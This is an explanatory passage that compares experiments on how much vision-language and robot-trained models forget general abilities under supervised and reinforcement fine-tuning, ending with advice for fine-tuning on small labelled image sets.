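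Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on written answers, and Yu and colleagues trained it on robot actions. After five rounds of training on written answers, its score on POPE fell only from 87.2% to between 80.8% and 84.6% with the supervised and standard reinforcement methods, while robot training took it to 0.04%. The studies differed enormously in the amount of training, but also in what the models were learning to produce. Luo and colleagues' model kept training on written answers throughout, and its larger losses were in harder skills such as reading charts, where supervised training lowered one score from 71.6% to 40.6%.

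Some of the model's forgetting was probably also a change in how it answered questions rather than a loss of knowledge. In the supervised run, its accuracy on the medical questions dropped from 69.1% to 43.0% when it trained on puzzles, then rose to 52.1% after it trained on financial charts, which are very unlikely to have retaught it medicine.

### When the dataset is small

Few of these experiments used small datasets. Yu and colleagues trained on two large robot collections, one of which holds about 25,000 episodes. They also taught a real robot arm a task from 300 demonstrations, but only after pretraining on more than 250,000 episodes, and they measured the arm's success rather than its general abilities. Hu and colleagues started with a model that had seen only ten demonstrations from the set of bowl tasks, and their supervised comparison used 432 demonstrations and 600 steps. The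 reinforcement learning needed thousands of attempts, which are easier to run in a simulator than on a real robot.

The experiments by Luo and colleagues come closest to fine-tuning on a small set of labelled images. Their medical dataset has about 1,400 training examples and their navigation dataset 1,500, similar in size to Xia's sets for CLIP. Training on navigation lowered accuracy on the medical questions by 1.7 points with supervised training, and by 5.8 and 1.5 points with the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and GSPO. The next round, on 5,300 mathematics problems, lowered navigation accuracy by 20, 35 and 26 points respectively, so reinforcement learning did not cause less forgetting at every step. Luo and colleagues tested general ability only after all five rounds, so it is unclear how much one small round reduces it.

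CPO would not help with a single dataset. It protects only weights that changed in earlier rounds, so the first round is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Writing the training answers in ordinary language, in a form the model already uses, is an easy precaution with a dataset of any size. Reinforcement learning is also possible when a program can check the answers, as it can with class labels, although none of these studies tried it on a few hundred images. When testing the model, it helps to count the replies that contain a usable answer before counting the correct ones. If most replies contain no usable answer, the model may still recognise objects well enough, and a few examples of properly written answers may be an easier first fix than retraining it to do so.
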